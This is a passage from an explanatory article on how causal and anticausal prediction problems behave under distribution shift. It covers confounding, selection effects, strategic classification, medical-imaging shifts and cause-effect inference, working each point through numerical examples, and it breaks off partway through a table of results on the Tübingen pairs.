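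Causal prediction has a similar gap, because the model's input is a record of the cause and not the cause itself. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will cancel. It may also fall because a database fault fills in zeros for some users, who keep listening and are no more likely to cancel.

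Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1-score, a common measure of accuracy, without using the new labels. One method assumed covariate shift and gave more weight to old users whose recorded activity resembled the new users'. Another assumed that the records had changed but the outcomes had not. A baseline assumed that the score had not changed.

| Average error in the estimated F1-score | Users listen less | Database fault | Both |
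|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Assume covariate shift | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Assume changed records | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method was the most accurate where its assumption was true and worse than doing nothing where it was false. The faults were simulated in one data set, so the sizes of the errors won't carry over to other systems. The cause of the errors will still apply, because a true zero and a missing record mean different things but give the model the same input.

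*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term acquisition shift for a change in how scanners turn a patient's anatomy into an image. Acquisition shift can occur in both causal and anticausal prediction, and it requires a different remedy from a change in the patients. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there is different. Reweighting the training patients to resemble the new ones doesn't help, because the readings need recalibrating.

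Some inputs are neither causes nor effects of the target. In Van Amsterdam's example, lung cancer is predicted from yellow fingers, and smoking causes both. If fewer people smoke, but smoking still affects fingers and lungs as before, yellow fingers more often come from something else, such as paint or spices, and become a weaker sign of cancer. P(Y|X) therefore changes. P(X|Y) changes too, because a smaller share of people with lung cancer are smokers. Calibration and discrimination can therefore both change.

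Most real predictors combine several kinds of input, which can help. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* considers a target with two inputs, a context and a measurement that depends on both the context and the target. If only the distribution of contexts changes, the chance of the target given both inputs stays the same. Suppose the context is age, and half of the clinic's patients are old, with a prevalence of 18%, and half are young, with a prevalence of 2%. The overall prevalence is 10%, as before, and a positive test means a 50% chance of disease overall, 66% for the old and 16% for the young. The clinic then opens a branch where all the patients are young. For a patient there who tests positive, a predictor that uses only the test still gives 50%, about three times too high, while one that also uses age correctly gives 16%.

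This is label shift for the first predictor and covariate shift for the second. So an anticausal predictor can stay correct when prevalence changes, if its inputs include whatever caused the change. It can still fail if prevalence changes for another reason. For example, if the disease becomes more common among the young, both predictors go wrong.

### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

To draw a conclusion about the predictor from an observed shift, we need some claim about how many things change at once. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) offers the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, already mentioned, which says that small changes tend to be local and usually don't affect all the causal factors together. The paper cites the economist Herbert Simon's invariance criterion as a precursor. Under that criterion, the true causal order is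 the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

At the clinic, the hypothesis leaves two explanations, a change in prevalence alone or a change in the test alone. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often each kind of change happens, and those frequencies have to come from the clinic's own records. Suppose prevalence shifts noticeably in one month out of ten and the test changes, independently, in one month out of a hundred. Before we consider the size of the shift, a change in prevalence alone is then about eleven times as likely as a change in the test alone.

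"Small", "tend" and "usually" are vague, so researchers who use the hypothesis have to make it precise, and they do so in different ways. Perry and colleagues require that at least one mechanism changes between domains and at least one does not. This is a strong condition with two variables, where exactly one mechanism must change, but with twenty it allows nineteen changes, which few people would call sparse. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) starts by assuming that each mechanism has a 10% chance of changing in a new domain. A system with twenty mechanisms would then have two changed ones on average, and only about one new domain in eight would have none.

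None of these papers establishes how often real shifts are sparse. Perry and colleagues describe sparsity as a hypothesis that is hard to verify. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) defends the assumption by pointing to deliberate interventions, which in biology usually target one feature at a time. This defense is reasonable for a laboratory, where someone chooses what to change, but less convincing for a model deployed at another hospital, where the patients, the equipment and the definition of the disease may all differ at once.

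Butler and colleagues write that shifts in several parts of the joint distribution at once are "more common than not in healthcare". The apparent conflict with the hypothesis is partly a matter of definition, because they include any shift in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Label shift changes both, even though only P(Y) changes in the causal factorisation. A single change in an unrecorded common cause, such as smoking in the yellow fingers example, also looks like several changes. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* makes the same distinction between shifts that occur in the full system and those that appear once some variables are hidden.

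Sparsity therefore depends on which variables we measure. Perry and colleagues imagine a scale from the microscopic laws of physics, where no mechanism ever shifts, to a description with so few variables that omitted causes make every mechanism shift. They suppose that useful causal models lie in between. A clinic that records only a test result and a diagnosis is near the coarse end, and adding the patient's age and the test's batch number would move it part of the way towards the microscopic end.

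## When do a cause and its mechanism change together?

The distribution of a cause and its mechanism can change together when they share a hidden common cause, when a rule determines which cases enter the data, when the mechanism has adapted to its inputs, or when people react to the predictor. They can also change together because of how we define the variables, if a category such as "ill" covers different conditions in different places.

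### Hidden common causes

Suppose a model predicts heart disease from whether people exercise. Exercise lowers the risk, so this is causal prediction. But older people exercise less, and they also have more heart disease whether or not they exercise. If the data don't include age, the model learns an average over age groups:

P(E|C) = Σ P(E|C,U) P(U|C)

Here U is the common cause, age, and the sum runs over its values. Both P(U|C) and P(C) depend on the ages of people in the population, so a change in the age distribution normally alters the cause distribution and the apparent mechanism together.

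Suppose 20% of old people and 80% of young people exercise. Old people have a 10% risk if they exercise and a 20% risk if they don't, while for young people the risks are 1% and 2%.

| | Town where 50% are old | Town where 80% are old |
|---|---|---|
| Share who exercise | 50% | 32% |
| Risk for those who exercise | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Risk for those who don't | 16.4% | 18.9% |

People who exercise have almost twice the risk in the second town as in the first, although people of the same age and with the same exercise habits have the same risk in both.

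Schölkopf and colleagues exclude cases where a cause and its mechanism change together from their two-variable setting, but they credit Storkey with describing data sets that differ in a common cause. Butler and colleagues call a change in the common cause a confounder shift and consider it particularly important in healthcare.

### Selection on a common effect

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, C and E, and records the result only if at least one shows 1. Among the recorded results, three outcomes are equally likely, and C shows 1 in two of them, so P(C=1) = 2/3. If C shows 0, E must show 1, so P(E=1|C=0) = 1. If the person starts recording every result, both probabilities fall to 1/2. The coins themselves haven't changed, and neither ever influenced the other.

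A less strict rule has a similar effect. If a fraction r of the double zeros enters the records, then

P(C=1) = 2/(3 + r) and P(E=1|C=0) = 1/(1 + r)

Anyone who knows that the coins are fair and how the rule works can calculate one probability from the other. If C is 1 in 60% of the records, r must be 1/3, so P(E=1|C=0) must be 75%. Under the independence assumption, this calculation should be impossible.

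The problem arises because the rule depends on E. Leaving out half the cases with C = 0, regardless of E, would change P(C) but not P(E|C), which is ordinary covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues report that Storkey's list also includes selection on an effect of E alone. This too distorts both P(C) and P(E|C) if C influences E.

In an imagined population described by Butler and colleagues, heart failure and severe asthma are independent, but either can lead to hospital admission. A specialist hospital admits only severe cases, so a patient there without severe asthma probably has severe heart failure. A model trained on that hospital's records will associate severe asthma with a lower risk of readmission for heart failure. At a community hospital that admits patients more freely, that association is weaker, so the model mispredicts readmission.

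### Mechanisms that adapted to their inputs

Engineers design a dam for the floods they expect on its river. If rainfall is the cause and downstream flooding is the effect, the dam is part of the mechanism, and its height contains information about the rainfall. But if the rainfall suddenly changes, the dam stays the same. A mechanism adapted to its cause can therefore violate the information part of the assumption while the part about change still holds, until the mechanism is adapted again, as when someone rebuilds the dam.

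Learning can make this delay much shorter. *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure of a changing environment* (2021) models a system that regulates itself in response to fluctuating inputs. When the inputs were correlated and the system had enough regulators, it outperformed the best possible strategy that treats the inputs as independent. The paper attributes this to the system having learned the correlation. In such a system, the response to an input depends on earlier inputs, so a lasting change in P(C) also changes P(E|C). The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens.

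A doctor who reads scans may adapt in the same way. Suppose she reports a tumour whenever she thinks one is more likely than not. If 10% of her patients have tumours, a scan has to be more than 9 times as likely with a tumour as without one before she reports it. If 30% have tumours, it only has to be about 2.3 times as likely. As tumours become more common, she will catch a larger share of them and also raise false alarms for a larger share of the patients without one.

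In the splicing example, the sequences and the machinery that processes them may change together, because the genome encodes the machinery and natural selection acts on both. A predictor could still transfer between related species if the machinery changes much more slowly than the sequences.

### People who respond to the predictor

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have savings above £1,000, and 5% of them default, compared with 25% of the rest. The lender starts approving only applicants with savings above £1,000. When applicants learn of this rule, 200 of the others borrow money from relatives for the day of the application. The share of applicants with savings above £1,000 rises from 50% to 70%, and their default rate rises from 5% to 11%, so P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed together.

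Researchers call this strategic classification, because people change their features to get a better decision. The predictor becomes wrong here because the borrowed money changes the feature but not the applicant's ability to repay. If the 200 applicants had saved the money instead of borrowing it, and if savings themselves prevent default, the predictor could have stayed correct.

Performative prediction is the broader term for predictions that influence what they predict. If an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) leads doctors to treat patients early, fewer patients with warning signs will develop it. A model retrained on the new records may underestimate the danger of those signs.

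Economists of the Chicago School raised a similar problem before machine learning researchers did. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright describes their argument in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), citing Robert Lucas's 1976 work. They argued that causal principles in an economy depend on people's preferences, habits and technology. A government that uses such a principle to steer the economy is likely to alter these, and the principle then stops holding. A test on old data can't detect this kind of failure, because the policy or predictor that causes it was not yet in use when the data were collected.

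### Coarse variables

Disease status is "not truly binary", as Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose is above a cut-off, but people on the same side of the cut-off can have very different levels. Suppose a quick test becomes more likely to give a positive result as glucose rises, and two towns each have 1,000 residents:

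| Blood glucose | Chance of a positive test | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the cut-off | 5% | 600 | 300 |
| Just below | 25% | 200 | 300 |
| Just above | 75% | 150 | 200 |
| Well above | 95% | 50 | 200 |

Diabetes prevalence is 20% in the first town and 40% in the second. The test detects 80% of cases in the first town and 85% in the second, because more of the second town's cases are severe. Specificity is 90% in the first town and 85% in the second, because more of the second town's healthy residents are close to the cut-off. The test responds the same way to each glucose level in both towns. The mechanism appears to change only because "diabetic" and "healthy" each cover several glucose levels, and the mix of levels differs between the towns.

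The meaning of a category can also change while the patients stay the same. Butler and colleagues mention the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which a more sensitive diagnostic tool moves patients from one disease stage to another. Suppose three patients with early-stage cancer will live 10, 8 and 3 more years, and two with late-stage cancer will live 2 and 1. A better scan shows that the patient with 3 years left has late-stage cancer. Nobody lives any longer as a result, but average survival rises from 7 to 9 years in the early group and from 1.5 to 2 in the late group.

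Official definitions change too. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose criteria changed from signs of inflammation in Sepsis-2 to signs of organ dysfunction in Sepsis-3. A model trained on Sepsis-2 labels predicts a different condition from the one Sepsis-3 defines.

### How sensitivity and specificity vary

Label shift, applied to diagnosis, implies that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Murad and colleagues examined this with meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence. They excluded studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, since the prevalence in such studies is not a reliable estimate. That left 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests in 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the studies into four groups by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct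 result:

| Prevalence group | Odds of detecting a case, relative to the lowest group | Odds of clearing a healthy person, relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common, as in the glucose example. In the group with the highest prevalence, the 95% confidence intervals were 1.37 to 1.58 for sensitivity and 0.44 to 0.51 for specificity, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

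A smaller analysis by Leeflang and colleagues used 23 meta-analyses. For each one, they modeled sensitivity and specificity together, with prevalence as an explanatory variable. Specificity again tended to be lower at higher prevalence, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, the association was statistically significant in about a third of the meta-analyses. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have been too small to find the pattern in sensitivity.

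None of this shows that prevalence itself changes how a test works. Murad and colleagues think prevalence may stand in for severity, partly because specialist clinics see both more disease and sicker patients. An imperfect reference standard, the method used to decide who has the disease, could also produce an association between prevalence and accuracy. The reviews are little help in choosing between these explanations, because only 14 of the 92 discussed whether the mix of patients might affect accuracy.

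The mix of patients can matter a great deal even for a single test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. If a patient had a 10% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 65% in the lower-pressure group and 30% in the higher-pressure group.

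Suppose prevalence at the original clinic rises from 10% to 30%, and the test changes as much as it did between the lowest and highest groups in Murad and colleagues' analysis. Sensitivity then rises from 90% to 93% and specificity falls from 90% to 81%, so a positive test now means a 68% chance of disease. The label shift correction still gives the earlier figure of 79%, which is 11 points too high. This is closer than the old predictor's 50%, which is 18 points too low.

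Label shift is a useful approximation for diagnosis, but how good it is depends on why the prevalence changed. An outbreak that produces more cases of the usual severity should leave the test's accuracy about the same. Moving the test from a general practice to a specialist clinic will probably change its accuracy, because the clinic's patients have already been selected by referral.

### Class size in Tennessee and California

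Cartwright objects more generally that the causal principles behind policies are "both local and fragile", because they depend on an underlying structure that may differ from place to place. She compares three toasters, priced from about £41 to £158, that do the same job but presumably differ inside. If even toasters differ, she argues, we need evidence before assuming that two populations share a causal structure.

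Cartwright's later essay *Will Your Policy Work?* uses class size as its main example. In the 1980s, Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned pupils to small classes of 12 to 17 or larger ones of 22 to 26. The economist Rockoff describes it as the largest class size experiment ever conducted, with 79 schools and 328 classes. WestEd, an education research organisation, reports that pupils in the small classes did better in all subjects.

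In the spring of 1996, California passed a law to reduce class sizes, and schools had widely done so by the autumn. The number of classes rose by 28%, so the state needed 18,400 more teachers. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, held classes in unsuitable rooms and took space from other activities that help children learn. Cartwright reports that results generally did not improve and in some cases got worse.

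Her 2012 paper explains the difference with an equation for the outcome Y of a pupil u:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u) X(u) + W(u)

X is the policy, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is a baseline. The term b is the effect of the policy on that pupil, and it depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, such as a good teacher and a proper room. A randomised trial measures the average of b in the places where it is run. Suppose smaller classes raise a pupil's score by 5 points if both support factors are present and have no effect otherwise. The average gain is then 4.5 points where 90% of classes have both, and 2 points where 40% do.

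In California, the policy reduced b, because smaller classes used up the supply of good teachers and rooms. Changing the cause therefore changed the mechanism, which violates even the weaker, no-influence version of independence. The damage to teaching seems to have been mostly temporary. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) found that the share of teachers with little or no experience fell almost back to its earlier level within a few years, and concluded that the loss of teaching quality came mostly at the start.

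Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, bring this example into machine learning and describe such variation as the norm. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that a mechanism can be expected to stay stable only if the model includes all of its inputs. On this view, class size is only one input to the mechanism, and the combined effect of class size, teacher quality and room quality might well be the same in both states.

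Cartwright could accept much of this, since her remedy for California is also a model that lists the support factors. The disagreement is about how often anyone can complete the list. Machlanski and colleagues say that the features rarely include all the causes of a target. The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because one can attribute any failure afterwards to a missing input. It is useful only to someone who can name the relevant inputs before moving to a new place and has data on the combinations that occur there. For example, an experiment in schools with enough good teachers can't show how small classes work without them.

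### The same data, different remedies

Butler and colleagues warn that a changed mechanism, a shifted confounder and selection can all leave the same trace in the data, a change in P(Y|X), but need different remedies. The coins show how complete the resemblance can be. Suppose the records at site A contain no double zeros and the other three outcomes equally often, while all four outcomes are equally common at site B. At least three explanations fit both sets of records exactly:

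| Explanation | How the sites differ | What a predictor trained at A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Both sites toss the same fair coins, but A leaves out double zeros | Information about the cases A left out |
| Changed mechanism | At A, C really does force E to show 1 whenever C shows 0; at B it does not, and C shows 1 less often | New examples from B that include E |
| Shifted confounder | A hidden switch sets both coins to 0; it is never on at A and is on a quarter of the time at B | A record of the switch |

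If the third explanation is true, the predictor from A is still correct at B whenever the switch is off, so discarding it would waste good data. If the mechanism has changed, recording more variables at A won't help, because data from A can't show how C and E are related at B.

For their hospital example, Butler and colleagues propose weighting each admitted patient by 1/P(S=1|A,H), where S=1 means admission, A is asthma and H is heart failure. If the hospital admits half the patients of some type, each one admitted counts twice, to represent a similar patient who was turned away. Calculating the weights requires data on people the hospital did not admit. Weighting also fails if the hospital never admits some type of patient, just as no weighting of the records at site A can restore the double zeros. As an alternative, Butler and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge that asthma and heart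 failure are independent in the general population.

For a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, Butler and colleagues would instead leave out whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. They would rely on a biomarker that they expect to be stable across clinics. If a clinic prescribes donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there will raise false alarms at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. If data from the new clinic are available in advance, Butler and colleagues would consider keeping the prescription as an input and adjusting for the new policy.

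Butler and colleagues analyze these cases theoretically and don't test the remedies on patient data. In each case, the choice of remedy depends on what the hospital's staff know about its admission and prescribing policies.

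## How can one tell which direction a prediction problem runs in?

One can usually tell the direction from how the data were produced. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb for language tasks: the variable that existed first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other variable from it. When a translator turns an English sentence into Spanish, the English sentence is the cause, because a different English sentence would have led to a different translation, while editing the translation doesn't change the original.

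The proviso excludes pairs such as yellow fingers and lung cancer, where one may appear years before the other but smoking causes both.

By this rule, summarising an article is causal prediction, because a person reads the article and then writes the summary. Marking the grammatical structure of a sentence is causal too, since linguists do it after someone else has written the sentence. Inferring an attribute of the author, such as age, from a text is anticausal.

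### The same task in both directions

Some tasks can run in either direction, depending on how people collected the data. In intent classification, for example, the goal is to work out what the writer of a message wants, such as a refund or technical help. If writers state their intent before they write, the intent causes the text and the task is anticausal. If other people read the finished messages and label them, the text causes the label and the task is causal. The messages and the possible labels can be the same in both cases.

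Jin and colleagues find the same difference between two well-known question-answering datasets. Annotators for SQuAD wrote questions about a given passage, so the answer came before the question, and a model that answers the question predicts a cause from its effect. In Natural Questions, the questions came first, from sources such as search queries, and annotators then supplied the answers, so answering them is causal prediction.

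The difference matters for a vague question such as "Who won the cup?" If annotators write questions from football articles, the answer is probably a football team. Switching to tennis articles is a label shift, and it changes the answer to the same question. If annotators instead answer each question as it stands, a change in what people ask about should not change the answer to any particular question.

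Direction can even vary within one data set. Developers of translation systems commonly pool all the English–Spanish sentence pairs they can find. For a system that translates English into Spanish, pairs originally translated from English are causal examples, and pairs originally translated from Spanish are anticausal. The direction therefore depends on the individual examples as well as the task.

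Knowing the direction does not guarantee that the cause and the mechanism are independent. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classroom, where the person asking may know who will answer and adjust the question accordingly. The question still causes the answer, but the choice of questions contains information about how people answer.

### Images that people have labelled

Researchers disagree about which direction image recognition runs in because a labelled photograph involves two causal steps. The cat causes the photograph, and the photograph causes an annotator to write "cat". Predicting the animal from the photograph is therefore anticausal, while predicting the annotator's label from it is causal.

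*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) presents the disagreement as a conversation between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf called digit recognition anticausal, because the pixels are an effect of the digit the writer had in mind. Eric replies that most problems with labelled examples are causal, because the model predicts human annotations and is meant to imitate the annotators. He adds that data sets often use several annotators per image so that the image comes close to determining the label. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, P(Y|X) stays the same.

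Irma concludes that this would explain why ordinary training works so well on such problems. She also gives an exception, an X-ray image whose label comes from a tumour biopsy on the same patient, not from someone looking at the X-ray. The two views concern different targets and can both be correct, although *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents them as opposites.

The two causal directions lead to different predictions when class frequencies change. Suppose 2% of handwritten ones and 2% of handwritten sevens come out as the same ambiguous stroke, and no other digit does. Where ones and sevens are equally common, half of these strokes are meant as sevens. On price tags where sevens are three times as common as ones, 75% are. But if 60% of annotators who see the stroke on its own call it a seven, 60% will also call it a seven when it comes from a price tag, because it looks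 the same.

| Chance that the ambiguous stroke is a seven | Ones and sevens equally common | Sevens three times as common |
|---|---|---|
| According to what the writer meant | 50% | 75% |
| According to the annotator's label | 60% | 60% |

A model that predicts annotators' labels therefore stays correct, and adjusting it for the new class frequencies would make it wrong, but a model that predicts what writers meant needs the adjustment. A shop reading its price tags wants to know what the writer meant, so its problem is anticausal even if annotators supplied the training labels.

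Eric's argument also requires annotators to judge each image by itself. If they know the images come from price tags, they may label more of the ambiguous strokes as sevens, just as the doctor in the earlier example reports more tumours when tumours become more common. The label still comes from the image, but P(Y|X) now changes with the class frequencies.

For clear images, the two views lead to the same prediction, because label shift leaves a correct prediction of 100% unchanged. The dispute therefore matters little in practice for sharp photographs of cats and dogs, but much more for blurred or borderline images, including many medical images.

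### Five shifts in medical imaging

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker suggest finding the direction with a thought experiment in which someone digitally edits the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label.

When radiologists outline brain tumours on scans by eye, different pixels would lead to different outlines, so predicting the outline from the scan is causal. This remains true if the radiologists already know the diagnosis, because they still use the scan to decide where to draw. A model trained on these outlines learns to imitate the radiologists, including their mistakes about where the tumour ends.

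Predicting the label of a skin lesion from a photograph can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the label was made. If a dermatologist looks at the lesion and calls it benign, suspicious or malignant, its appearance affects the label, so the task is causal. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change it. The biopsy result stands in for the cancer itself, which affects how the lesion looks, so the task is anticausal. Timing alone would give the wrong answer for the biopsy label, because the biopsy usually comes after the photograph. Castro and colleagues add that doctors only send patients for a biopsy if the lesion looks suspicious, so the biopsied lesions are a selected sample.

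The thought experiment does not settle every case. If editing the image would leave the label unchanged, the target may cause the image, or something else may cause both. Labels taken from radiology reports are also hard to classify, because the radiologist may have based the report on the scan alone or mainly on blood tests, and someone has to find out which.

Once the direction is known, Castro and colleagues distinguish shifts by the factor that changes. They add a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly. With Y as the label, the causal factorisation is

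- P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X) in a causal task, where anatomy affects the image and the image affects the label;
- P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z) in an anticausal task, where the disease affects the anatomy and the anatomy affects the image.

Each of their five shifts changes one of these factors:

| Shift | Direction | Factor that changes | Example | Can it be corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z) | Older patients | The old predictor remains valid if the training data cover the new patients |
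| Annotation | Causal | P(Y\|X) | Less experienced annotators | Not without assumptions about the change; may require new labels |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y) | A higher share of patients with the disease | Yes, if the new prevalence is known or can be estimated |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(Z\|Y) | The disease changes the anatomy differently | Not without strong assumptions about the change |
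| Acquisition | Either | P(X\|Z) | A different scanner | Often in part, by aligning scans and adjusting their brightness |

Several shifts can happen together. In one example from the paper, researchers train a tumour-outlining model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, mostly of older patients. Hospitals then use it on younger patients scanned at 1.5 tesla, which causes both an acquisition shift and a population shift.

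The two factorisations also show why a new scanner affects causal and anticausal tasks differently. In a causal task, it changes P(X|Z), and therefore P(X), but P(Y|X) is a separate factor and can stay the same, in which case the change is a covariate shift. In an anticausal task, it changes P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) normally changes as a result.

For instance, suppose 20% of the lesions at a skin clinic are malignant, and 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones look dark in the clinic's pictures. Half of the dark-looking lesions are then malignant. A new camera takes darker pictures, in which 95% of malignant and 50% of benign lesions look dark, so only 32% of the dark-looking lesions are malignant. A model that learned to predict biopsy results from darkness with the old camera is now wrong. But a dermatologist who sees only the pictures and calls 90% of dark-looking lesions suspicious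 will do so with either camera. A model that predicts her labels therefore stays correct, although the labels have become a poorer guide to cancer.

Recent surveys often overlook this difference. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists scanners and imaging protocols as common sources of covariate shift without specifying whether the task is causal or anticausal. It also lists scanners under conditional shift, its term for a change in P(X|Y). Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, state that covariate shift occurs only where the input causes the target. Yet they treat acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift, even though their survey is about disease classification, where the label may well come from a biopsy. Anyone who follows them may wrongly assume that P(Y|X) stayed the same when the scanner changed.

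### Inputs that include both causes and effects

A model that predicts a disease often uses both risk factors, which are causes of the disease, and symptoms, which are effects. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, show how to combine them. They write X_C for the cause features and X_E for the effect features, and assume that the causes influence the effects only through the target Y. The joint distribution is then the product of P(X_C), P(Y|X_C) and P(X_E|Y).

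To get the probability of Y given all the inputs, we divide this product by P(X_C, X_E), which is the same product summed over every value y of the target. P(X_C) appears in both and cancels:

P(Y|X_C, X_E) = P(Y|X_C) P(X_E|Y) / Σ_y P(y|X_C) P(X_E|y)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so P(Y|X_C, X_E) is proportional to P(Y|X_C) P(X_E|Y). The first factor is a causal prediction of the disease from its risk factors, and multiplying by the second updates this prediction using the symptoms.

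The earlier clinic example with old and young patients follows this formula. A positive result is 9 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 9. The odds rise from 18:82 to 162:82 for old patients, a probability of 66%, and from 2:98 to 18:98 for young patients, a probability of 16%.

Since P(X_C) has cancelled, the predictor stays correct when the distribution of risk factors changes, even though this also changes how common the disease and its symptoms are. A change in P(Y|X_C) or P(X_E|Y) normally makes the predictor wrong. P(Y|X_C) changes if the disease acquires a new cause that the inputs don't include, such as a contaminated water supply. P(X_E|Y) changes if the test becomes less reliable or a new variant of the disease causes different symptoms.

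For this reason von Kügelgen and colleagues require that the domain does not act directly on the effect features. If it does, an effect feature such as a test result has two causes, the disease and the domain, and the probability of disease given the patient's features, P(Y|X_C, X_E), depends on the domain. Suppose a second laboratory uses a test that wrongly flags 30% of healthy people instead of 10%. A positive result there multiplies the odds of disease by 3 instead of 9, so an old patient who tests positive has a 40% chance of disease instead of 66%.

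The assumption that causes act on effects only through the target is stricter than necessary. Smoking, for example, causes coughing even in people without lung cancer. If 80% of people with lung cancer cough, compared with 40% of healthy smokers and 10% of healthy non-smokers, a cough doubles the odds of cancer for a smoker and multiplies them by 8 for a non-smoker. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) allows for this by replacing P(X_E|Y) with P(X_E|Y, X_C). P(X_C) still cancels, so a change in the number of smokers doesn't change the correct prediction for a given person.

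This more general version can also handle some domains that act on the effect features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues include in X_C any input that influences the effects of the target but not the target itself, such as the type of test a laboratory uses. They call such an input a spouse feature. If the test type is an input and the training data contain both types, the model can learn that a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 with one test and by 3 with the other. Sending more samples to the second laboratory then changes only P(X_C). Including the test type does not help with a fault that nobody has recorded.

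Both papers assume that someone already knows which inputs are causes and which are effects. Doctors can often tell which is which for risk factors and symptoms. In other cases, nobody may know which of two measurements influences the other, and the measurements themselves may be the only evidence.

### Inferring the direction from data

Since any joint distribution fits both directions, methods that infer the direction from data have to restrict what a mechanism can look like. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, study one such restriction, the additive noise model:

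Y = f(X) + N, where N is statistically independent of X

The function f can be any curve, but the noise N must have the same distribution for every value of the cause. Such a model usually exists only in the causal direction. The procedure for finding that direction has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and calculate the residuals, which are the actual values of Y minus the predicted ones.
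2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X. Mooij and colleagues use a statistic that can also detect dependence without correlation, for example residuals that average zero everywhere but spread out as X grows.
3. Repeat both steps with X and Y exchanged.
4. Choose as the cause the variable on which the residuals depend less.

The earlier example of a gauge shows why this can work. The gauge adds an error between 0 and 0.5 to a true value between 0 and 1, and both are uniformly distributed. For any true value, the possible readings span a range of width 0.5. The range of possible true values, however, varies with the reading. It is 0 to 0.1 for a reading of 0.1, 0.25 to 0.75 for a reading of 0.75, and 0.9 to 1 for a reading of 1.4. The residuals are independent of the input only when predicting the reading from the true value, so the procedure correctly picks the true value as the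 cause.

The procedure fails if the function is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow normal distributions. Suppose the true values and the errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The readings then have variance 2, and the true value equals half the reading plus noise with variance 1/2 that is independent of the reading. An additive noise model fits perfectly in both directions, so more data will not help. Mooij and colleagues cite proofs that other exceptions exist but require very specific combinations of function and distributions.

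If an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, Mooij and colleagues prove that a version of the procedure finds that direction given enough data. They do not prove that this direction is the causal one, but treat it as an empirical assumption. The assumption could fail if Y causes X through a more complicated mechanism and an additive noise model happens to fit from X to Y. They also assume no hidden common cause, selection or feedback. The procedure always returns one of the two directions, even when neither variable causes the other, as with storks and births.

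To see how often the assumption holds, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of real variables with a known causal direction, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of their best methods, based on additive noise, was right for 63% of the pairs, give or take 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that some methods can distinguish cause from effect, but that statistically significant conclusions would require more pairs.

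The collection, called the Tübingen pairs, has since grown to 108 pairs, and researchers still use it to compare methods. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tried two versions of another test based on additive noise. *FoundCause* (2026) introduced a pretrained model that infers causal structure from data. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several older methods and added a simple one that uses a standard file compressor. This method sorts the values of each variable by the other and checks which ordering compresses better.

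| Source | Method | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooij and colleagues | Additive noise | 100 | 63% |
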